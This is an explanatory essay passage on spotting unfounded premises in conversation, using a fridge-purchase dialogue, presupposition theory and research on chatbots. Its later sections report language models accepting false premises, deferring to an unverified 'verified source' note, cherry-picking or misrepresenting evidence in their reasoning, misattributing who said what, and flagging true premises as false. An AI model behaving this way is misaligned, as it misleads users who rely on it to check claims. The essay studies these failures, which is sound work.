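5. Marcus says, "The one I like is £650. Did you know that ours wastes £100 of electricity a year?"
6. Helen says, "No, I had no idea."
7. Marcus says, "And now the compressor's going, so that's £300 on top."
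8. Helen says, "Shouldn't somebody look at it first?"
9. Marcus says, "There's no point. As we agreed, it isn't worth repairing. The new one costs £350 more than the repair and saves £100 a year, so it pays for itself in three and a half years."
10. Helen says, "All right, order it."

The commitment record looks like this:

| Turn | Speaker | Move | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marcus | Asserts | The compressor might be failing |
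| 2 | Helen | Concedes | The compressor might be failing |
| 2 | Helen | Asserts | The fridge is nine years old |
| 3 | Marcus | Asserts | His brother paid £300 for a new compressor |
| 3 | Marcus | Implies | Theirs would need the same repair at a similar price |
| 4 | Helen | Asserts | £300 is a lot |
| 5 | Marcus | Asserts | The new fridge costs £650 |
| 5 | Marcus | Presupposes | The old fridge wastes £100 of electricity a year |
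| 6 | Helen | Answers without objecting | The old fridge wastes £100 of electricity a year |
| 7 | Marcus | Asserts, without the hedge | The compressor is failing |
| 8 | Helen | Challenges | The compressor is failing |
| 9 | Marcus | Presents as agreed | The fridge isn't worth repairing |
| 10 | Helen | Concedes | They should buy the new fridge |

Marcus's conclusion in turn 9 depends on four premises, and each needs its own check.

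In turn 1, compressor failure is only a possibility, and Helen accepts it only as that. By turn 7 the "might" is gone. The only reason given in between is the brother's fridge, which is some evidence but not much if fridges hum for many reasons. The premise therefore goes back to its original wording, that the compressor might be failing.

The £300 comes from one repair to a different fridge. When Helen says it's a lot, she is commenting on the price, not agreeing that they would have to pay it. The figure can stay as a rough guess at what a new compressor would cost.

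Marcus introduces the £100 inside a question about what Helen knows. Whether she answers yes or no, she leaves the figure unchallenged. Nobody gives a reason for the figure, and Helen's surprise shows it was new to her. They should withdraw it for now.

"As we agreed" in turn 9 is false. Neither of them has said before that the fridge isn't worth repairing, and Helen has just asked for somebody to look at it. Marcus may have taken "That's a lot" for agreement, so the phrase doesn't show that he is trying to trick her. But it discourages her from asking again, because she would seem to be going back on her word.

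Helen agrees to the purchase when she says "All right" in turn 10, but her agreement doesn't support any of the premises. The conversation supports only the conclusion that the fridge hums, it might need a new compressor, a new compressor might cost around £300, and neither of them knows what the fridge costs to run. They should find out what is wrong with it before ordering another.

Checking outside the conversation could then establish the numbers. Suppose a plug-in meter shows that the old fridge uses electricity at a rate of 330 kilowatt-hours a year, and the label on the new one lists 200. At 25p per kilowatt-hour, the new fridge would save 130 × £0.25, or about £32 a year. Suppose also that a repairer traces the hum to a worn fan, which would cost £90 to replace.

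| | Marcus's figures | With the meter reading | With the reading and the repairer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repair | £300 | £300 | £90 |
| Extra cost of the new fridge | £350 | £350 | £560 |
| Saving per year | £100 | £32.50 | £32.50 |
| Time to recover the extra cost | 3.5 years | 10.8 years | 17.2 years |

On these figures, the new fridge would probably wear out before it paid for itself. Even if the compressor had been failing, as Marcus said, the unsupported £100 would have made the new fridge look about three times as good an investment as it was.

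The check could also have proved Marcus right. If the old fridge had used 600 kilowatt-hours a year, replacing it would have saved exactly £100. The seventh step is there because a premise may still be true even if nobody noticed it enter the conversation. Marcus can also argue for the new fridge on other grounds, such as its size or the risk that a nine-year-old fridge will soon break down again, but he would have to give those reasons openly.

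### "Hey, wait a minute"

Helen's best chance to object was in turn 6. She could have used a reply that linguists use to detect presuppositions. Yablo explains the test in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, adapting it from a 2004 paper by von Fintel. Suppose someone says, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." A listener can sensibly reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you were going to the airport," since the speaker meant to tell the listener that. The test shows that the speaker asserted that they were going to the airport and presupposed that they had a guru.

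The test works best for presuppositions that come from the meanings of particular words, and it can miss others. For example, someone who says "The man with the martini is a philosopher" takes for granted which man that is, but nobody would reply, "Hey, I didn't know the martini drinker was that guy."

The standard wording is flawed as an objection because "know" is a factive verb. If Helen says "Wait a minute, I didn't know it wasted £100," she points out that the claim is new but still grants it, much as she did with "No, I had no idea." This doesn't matter to a linguist who only wants to find the presupposition. To challenge the claim, Helen needs to say something like "Wait a minute, does it? Where does the £100 come from?"

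A listener who knows a premise is false can say so directly. In a Stanford course handout, the linguist Chris Potts (2025) gives the example "Just a second: Sam never smoked!" as a reply to "Sam quit smoking." The replies "No, he didn't" and "I doubt it" don't challenge the premise that Sam used to smoke.

Potts also includes part of a police interrogation about a mass murder at a temple in Phoenix. The interrogator tells the suspect, "You know who you were with." The suspect answers, "No I don't," which denies that he knows who the others were but not that he was with them. He has to keep insisting separately that he wasn't there.

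But a flat denial sometimes works. Yablo quotes an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson in which a seller tells a buyer that the lodger next door has bid double, when no such lodger exists. The buyer can reply "That's false" and explain that nobody lodges there. The explanation shows which part of the claim the buyer rejects.

### Blocking a presupposition

The philosopher Rae Langton uses the term "blocking" for replies that challenge what a remark presupposes. In lectures summarised in Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), Langton discusses the remark "Even George could win," which presupposes that George is an unpromising candidate. Listeners let that claim stand if they stay silent, but any of them can block it by asking, "Wait a minute, what do you mean, 'even'?" Langton calls a new claim introduced this way "back-door testimony" because the speaker informs people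 of something without openly telling them.

Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, break the typical block into two steps, in which the listener first states what the speaker left unsaid and then denies it. In their example, three men see a woman called Sarah in a large SUV, and one of them says, "No doubt she'll have her husband park it for her." Replying "I don't think so" isn't enough, because someone could say that and still think Sarah drives well for a woman. The reply "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman? That's ridiculous" challenges the stereotype.

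The second step is optional. Asking "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman?" already stops the stereotype from being accepted unnoticed, and "What are you implying?" may do the same. In Caponetto and Cepollaro's account, a block succeeds if the claim no longer becomes common ground by default. The speaker may still argue for the claim, and even win, but has to do so openly. This standard is sensible for Helen, who doesn't know how much electricity the fridge uses and so has no grounds for denying the £100, but only needs Marcus to have to defend it.

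Langton makes the bolder claim that blocking can undo what a speaker did, not merely refute it. She argues that some speech acts depend on conditions that listeners help to supply, such as treating the speaker as having authority. When Marcus says "As we agreed," he speaks for both himself and Helen, and this closes the question only if she lets him. If she replies, "Hang on, I haven't agreed to that," the question stays open. How far this extends to other cases is debatable. Even when Helen stops a claim from counting as settled, she can't make herself forget hearing it.

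Saying the claim out loud is also risky. Caponetto and Cepollaro note that spelling out a stereotype may make it come to mind more readily, which could make people more inclined to believe it. Repeating a claim can also make it more believable, as it did in the climate experiments by Jiang and colleagues. So Helen may do better to ask where the figure comes from than to repeat "£100 a year" several times while disputing it.

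### Questions for common types of argument

Blocking gets a speaker to give a reason. The listener then has to judge it, and for this argumentation theorists use critical questions, which target the points where a particular type of argument tends to fail. These are some that Helen might need:

| Type of argument | What Marcus might say | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | "The man in the shop says it's finished." | Does he repair fridges? Has he seen this one? Does he earn commission? |
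| Similar case | "My brother's made the same noise." | Is it the same model? What else causes that noise? |
| Cause | "Our bills went up when the humming started." | What else changed? Did the price of electricity rise? |
| Popularity | "Everyone on our street has replaced theirs." | Did they have the same problem, or did they copy one another? |
| Slippery slope | "Repair it once and we'll be paying for repairs every year." | Why would the first repair lead to the next? Could we stop after one? |
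| Inconsistency | "You replaced your phone when it still worked." | Are the two cases alike? Does it affect whether the fridge needs replacing? |

Each of these arguments has some value. Walton points out that slippery slope arguments are often just incomplete, and that the way to deal with them is to fill in the missing steps. Accusing someone of inconsistency can also be fair, as it may have been when Smith's wife did it. But Walton warns that personal attacks often turn a discussion into a quarrel. Once Marcus and Helen are arguing about her phone, they are unlikely to return to discussing the fridge.

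An unanswered question doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If Marcus can't say what else causes the noise, the compressor may still be failing, but Helen has no reason yet to treat it as more than a possibility.

### Why silence can count as consent

Von Fintel describes two situations in which a listener will accept a new presupposition without comment. In one, the listener has no opinion about it and trusts the speaker to know. In the other, the listener doesn't want to challenge it, because it has little to do with what they care about and they want the conversation to go smoothly.

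Silence can still change what happens next. Von Fintel quotes an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason in which eight people at a conference are standing in the street, wondering where to eat. One of them asks for suggestions, picks a restaurant and sends someone to find two cabs. She has no authority to do this, and anyone could say, "Who do you think you are, deciding where to go for us?" Nobody objects, so she becomes the leader by acting as if she already was.

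Treating silence as agreement is reasonable when a group is choosing a restaurant, since the choice is the group's mostly because people go along with it. It is much less reasonable for a fact, such as how much electricity a fridge uses, which is the same whether or not Helen objects. If she says nothing about Marcus's figure, he can fairly assume that she is willing to continue on that basis, but he can't fairly cite her silence as evidence for the figure or tell her a week later that she agreed with it.

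However, blocking implies that the speaker tried to get away with something, and Caponetto and Cepollaro note that this can seem aggressive and provoke retaliation. The risk also depends on who objects. They cite research suggesting that a woman who confronts a sexist remark is more likely than a man to seem oversensitive or humourless. Employees and students run similar risks when they challenge a boss or a teacher. A junior colleague's failure to object in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that they agreed.

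Caponetto and Cepollaro suggest a gentler method, which they call bending, where the listener pretends to have understood something more acceptable. When the man says that Sarah will have her husband park the car, his friend can answer that she should indeed give her husband parking lessons, since he is so bad at it. Helen could treat Marcus's question as a proposal and say, "Good idea, let's measure how much it uses." This spares Marcus embarrassment, but it works fully only if he plays along, and it doesn't alert anyone else in the room to the problem.

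Withdrawing a claim has drawbacks too. *Nevermind*, a chapter on retraction, describes a dilemma for speakers who realise that something they said was wrong. Taking it back is cooperative, but they lose face and have to do extra talking and thinking. Marcus is more likely to withdraw the £100 figure if Helen asks about it in turn 6, before he has used it in a calculation, and if her question lets him say that he was only guessing.

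### Theory and experiment

Most of this comes from theory. Philosophers designed the commitment record to define fallacies precisely, not to describe how people keep track of conversations. The claims that unchallenged presuppositions enter the common ground and that blocking keeps them out come from analyses of how conversation works, supported mainly by examples. The eight steps combine these ideas for practical use, but they have not been tested as a method.

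The experiments on presupposed errors, repeated claims and hedges give people reasons to check, but none tested a way of checking. The research on who is penalized for objecting is about prejudice, so Helen may risk less by asking about electricity than it suggests.

Researchers could test the procedure by teaching it to a random half of participants and giving all of them transcripts of real decisions, some resting on sound premises and others on premises that nobody had established. They could then see whether the trained participants were better at telling the two kinds apart or only rejected more premises of both kinds, as may have happened with the inoculation games. The second outcome is plausible because someone who looks for unstated premises will always find some.

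### When checking isn't worth the effort

Even the first turn of the fridge conversation presupposes that Marcus and Helen have a fridge and that it has hummed before. Helen has no reason to question either presupposition, since she owns the fridge too and has presumably heard it hum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition, triggers "abound in everyday language", so checking them all would be impractical in a conversation.

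A false premise may also make no difference. Yablo quotes Stalnaker's example of two people discussing whether Daniels or O'Leary would make the better president, wrongly supposing that these are the candidates. The mistake makes the discussion a waste of time if they want to decide how to vote, but it hardly matters if they are interested in Daniels's and O'Leary's characters. So before checking a premise, it makes sense to ask whether the conclusion would change without it. Marcus's sum fails without the £100, but it would still hold if he had got the fridge's age wrong by a year.

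Whether a premise is worth checking also depends on the stakes. Suppose Helen thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the £100 figure is badly wrong, and that acting on it would then waste £300. Accepting the figure unchecked would cost her £75 on average, so it would be worth spending £15 on a meter that would reveal the mistake. If they were buying a £20 kettle, the same chance of a mistake would cost her at most £5 on average, and she might as well let Marcus choose.

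Some conversations, such as quarrels, aren't meant to establish anything. Walton notes that quarrels have almost no rules and do little to settle an issue, but let people vent their feelings. Someone in the middle of a quarrel won't welcome being asked where a premise first appeared. It is usually better to wait until the quarrel is over and then check only the claims that either person still wants to act on.

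## How reliably chatbots catch unfounded premises

Helen might ask a chatbot, "Why does our old fridge waste £100 of electricity a year?" instead of asking Marcus where he got the figure. If the chatbot answers with worn door seals and ageing compressors, it repeats Marcus's figure and adds reasons to believe it, while seeming to know about fridges and to have no stake in the purchase. She might also paste in the whole conversation and ask the chatbot to check it. A chatbot that accepts premises too readily would fail her in both cases, and the second failure may be worse because she would believe the conversation had been checked.

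### A question with a false premise

To test whether chatbots catch unfounded premises, researchers ask questions that presuppose something false and check whether the model objects. "How old is the king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. The reply "65" accepts the premise, while "There is no king of France" corrects it. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) point out that "65" leaves the mistake uncorrected and also leads the person who asked to think that someone else shares it. They leave it to later work to measure how much such replies change what users believe.

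The task dates from the early 2020s. One of the early datasets, CREPE (2022), took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so real people held its false premises.

### False premises about German politics

In two studies from 2025, the same three linguists asked GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, questions in German. Each model answered every question three times, and people sorted the replies by whether they accepted the question's premise, rejected it or were too vague to tell.

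For the first study, Lachenmaier and colleagues took the positions that four parties had stated on 38 issues before the 2024 European election, and wrote 882 loaded questions that each misstated one. One question asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls inside the EU. The AfD supports these controls, but Llama replied that many voters had been angry about its opposition.

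The second study, by Sieker and colleagues, used 1,104 prompts that placed a politician at a rival party's conference. One prompt was about whether the AfD resented a language course that one of its leaders had supposedly held at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama answered that it did, and that some members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject. GPT-4o did better when asked about the applause for a speech by the centre-left politician Lars Klingbeil. It answered that he had given no such speech, and that leading politicians don't usually speak at a rival's conference.

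| Model | Party positions: rejected | Party positions: accepted | Conferences: rejected | Conferences: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 84.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 15.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 2.4% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many false premises in the second study. A likely reason is that Sieker and colleagues made their premises blatantly false to test whether models would catch what any person should. The choice of trigger doesn't explain the difference, because the party questions all used factive verbs, and GPT-4o rejected 82% of the conference premises that used them.

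The differences within their study fit this. GPT-4o rejected 94% of premises about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, and 74% of those about likely ones, such as speeches. It also rejected more than 90% of premises that paired the AfD with the Left party or the CDU, but only 70% of those that paired neighbouring parties on the left. Wording had more effect on Llama, which rejected 21% of premises in plain questions and 9% when the question contained a word like "possibly". These results limit how far someone can rely on a chatbot to catch a manipulator, who would naturally choose a premise that sounds likely.

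Missing knowledge explains some of the failures on party positions. When Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether a party held a position, it answered correctly 76.5% of the time. But even when it answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false version in all three of its replies to a loaded question only 53% of the time. It seems to have left some false premises unchallenged despite having the information to reject them.

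Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid contradicting one another to save face. On the direct questions, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". The gap fits their explanation, but it would equally fit a general tendency to answer "yes". They also collected replies to questions with true premises but did not analyse them, so the figures don't show how often a model that rejects false premises would reject true ones.

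### How strongly the user puts it

Some newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice a bad premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models from 2025 with this reasoning turned on, and with it off or minimal. They phrased each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim.

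Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. The table shows the share of false claims that each of three reasoning models rejected, for each wording.

| Wording | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you verify whether…" | 78.8% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| "It has come to my attention that…" | 68.7% | 71.1% | 79.2% |
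| "It is widely accepted that…" | 63.4% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Request for an article confirming the claim | 50.2% | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| Demand for a report confirming the claim | 29.6% | 63.3% | 58.8% |

The first row contains no presupposition, and the models still missed 16% to 21% of the false claims, presumably because they lacked the relevant information. The last two rows are a slightly unfair test, since a request for a report confirming a claim calls for one-sided writing, and the model may have been following instructions. The fairest comparison with the first row is the third, where calling a false claim "widely accepted" raised the share missed by 8 to 15 percentage points.

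Stronger wording also made the models agree more with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 80% of these when the question was neutral and 91% when the user demanded a report. But its agreement was weaker evidence for a claim when the user was more insistent. If every false claim it left unchallenged counts as agreement, it was about 5 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one after a neutral question, and about 2.2 times as likely after a demand. Helen would therefore do better to ask "Does a fridge like ours waste £100 of electricity a year?" than to ask why it does.

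Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt somewhere in its intermediate steps. In 43%, the steps showed it picking out supportive facts, leaving out contrary ones or misrepresenting the evidence. Someone who read only the final answer would have missed most of this. The reasoning models' answers were also more decisive than those of the other models.

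The source cited for a premise can sway a chatbot, as can the user's tone. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated them with a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before. Most of the models were misled more often by the note than by a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

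Deferring to a verified source is reasonable, but in these prompts the only sign of verification was the note's own wording, which Marcus could add to his £100 in a few seconds. Kumar and Chopra found that suppressing the internal signal associated with deferring to sources in three open models still left considerable deference to users, and vice versa. So a developer who trains a chatbot not to flatter its users may leave it just as likely to defer to anything with a citation.

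### Rejecting true premises

Some of the apparent improvement in judgement in these tests comes from chatbots rejecting more claims, whether true or false. Reasoning made one small model, Qwen 3 8B, reject 67% of false claims instead of 55%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. A useless chatbot that challenged everything would get full marks on a test made up only of false premises.

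Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods for catching false premises on questions with and without them. One method first asks the model whether the question contains a false assumption. If the model answers yes, a second prompt tells it that the question contains at least one and asks it to explain the error. If that yes was a mistake, the second prompt asks the model to explain an error that doesn't exist.

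A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. To get the top mark, the chatbot had to explain the mistake clearly and correctly if the premise was false, but only had to answer without challenging the question if the premise was true.

To find out how often each kind turns up, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and judged that about 13% had false premises. (With so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 21%.) They used this to weight the average grades. The same sum works for the share of top marks:

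overall share = 0.13 × share on false premises + 0.87 × share on true premises

These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, working without outside evidence, on questions about cancer and on the Reddit questions from CREPE.

| Method | Cancer: false premises | Cancer: true premises | Cancer: overall | Reddit: false premises | Reddit: true premises | Reddit: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 91% | 70% | 100% | 96% |
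| Flagging | 92% | 5% | 16% | 81% | 37% | 43% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 86% | 85% |

Out of 1,000 cancer questions in the realistic mix, flagging would fully correct about 120 of the 130 false premises, 82 more than answering directly would. But it would fail to give a straight answer to about 826 of the 870 questions with a true premise.

Answering directly scored 91%, but a chatbot that never questioned a premise would score 87%, because most premises are true and the grade for those doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall, but this assumes that missing a false premise is as bad as challenging a true one. On the cancer questions, flagging would be better only if missing a false premise did about ten times as much harm as challenging a true one. For the tuned prompt, which software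 produced by repeatedly rewriting the instructions and keeping what worked on both kinds of question, that ratio is about 1.3. Leaving a patient with a wrong idea about a treatment could easily do more harm than that, so the tuned prompt looks like the better choice for the cancer questions, though probably not for the Reddit questions, where the ratio is between eight and nine.

When told to flag errors, the model flatly rejected 94% of the sound cancer questions, about the same as its success rate on the unsound ones, so an objection was no evidence that a question was unsound. When it answered directly, it objected to none of the 100 sound questions. An objection that a chatbot raises unprompted therefore deserves much more attention than one it raises after being told to look for mistakes. The wardens that advised people during conversations also raised false alarms about honest assistants,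 though the problem was milder.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. They asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each presupposition was true, one at a time. It called 93% of the false cancer claims false, but also 67% of the true ones, a ratio of only 1.4. The ratio was 3.6 on simpler claims from a database of facts, such as who someone's mother was, and web search raised that only to about 4. Reasoning made the model reject more of the true cancer claims.

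The prompt for this step allowed only two answers, "true" and "false", so a model that couldn't verify a claim apparently answered "false". Allowing "not established" as a third answer might avoid many of these mistakes, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it. That answer would also be right for Marcus's £100 figure until somebody checks it with a meter.

### Checking the transcript instead of the world

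All of these tests compare a premise with facts about the world. Helen can use them to learn whether the premise is supported, but not whether she and Marcus agreed on it. To check "As we agreed", a chatbot would have to find where the £100 first appears in the transcript, which it could do without knowing anything about fridges.

This second check is mostly careful reading, so it should be the easier of the two for a chatbot, but there is little evidence on whether it is.

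The closest test is *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), which gave six open models a list of 10 or 20 word pairs. The user supplied both words in half of the pairs, and the model had to think of the second word in the rest. When asked straight away who had supplied each word, the models always recognised their own. When asked only at the end of the list, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Guessing would have scored 50% on each.

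The models had a strong tendency to credit the user, doing so for about 76% of the user's words and 62% of their own. Attribution to the user therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. In the delayed test, the models' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Telling them after each answer whether it was correct brought both percentages to about 57%, so they got better at recognising their own words and worse at recognising the user's.

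If chatbots do this with claims, one could make a guess early in a conversation and later present it as the user's own point by saying "as you said". But isolated words have no context to help a model identify where they came from, and the models tested, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The results also varied enormously between models.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) gives two examples from real working sessions. In one, the user asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a section of a document they had been writing together, and the chatbot replied that "you've been sneaking" it in. In the other, a frustrated programmer needed to escape from a software framework that day but planned to return to it later. The chatbot called this the right decision and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", treating the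 planned return as something to avoid.

Bensen showed the second exchange to models from ten families, and none of them spotted the reversal without help. This result is preliminary, because Bensen alone chose the exchange, wrote the prompts and judged the answers. The chatbot's phrase could also mean that it wouldn't put anything off that day, and many of the models read it roughly that way.

Asking for a summary has its own risks. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations, including swapping the speakers and presenting what someone said as fact. A summary of the fridge conversation that begins "The old fridge wastes £100 a year" makes the second error. Helen needs to know that only Marcus said so, and the summary leaves that out.

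A claim may also be restated several times before the conclusion, so finding its last mention isn't enough. *Tokengeist* (2026) tests software that identifies which earlier parts of a conversation a model's answer depends on. Methods that went through the transcript once found 11% to 38% of those parts, while methods that worked backwards, checking what each turn depended on, found 82% to 94%. These tests measured what influenced the model, not whether a chatbot can report who said what, but they suggest that Helen should ask where the claim in turn 9 came from and then trace each source back in turn, instead of asking for the whole history at once.

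Other research addresses the question only indirectly. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) cites three sets of tests in which systems that store facts from past conversations did much worse when the conversations were long or had several speakers. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tests whether software can keep track of the same speaker across recordings of several meetings, and warns that a mistake can attribute a commitment to the wrong person. A direct test of Helen's request is hard to find. It would give current chatbots long written conversations in which people had already marked who introduced each premise, whether that person stated or presupposed it, and whether anyone knowingly accepted it. It would also need plenty of premises that everyone had agreed on, or a chatbot could do well by calling every premise unestablished.

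In the meantime, users can check a chatbot's answers about a transcript in seconds, unlike its answers about the world. If a chatbot tells Helen that she accepted the £100, she can ask for her exact words and the turn they came from, then look at the transcript, where the closest thing to an acceptance is "No, I had no idea."
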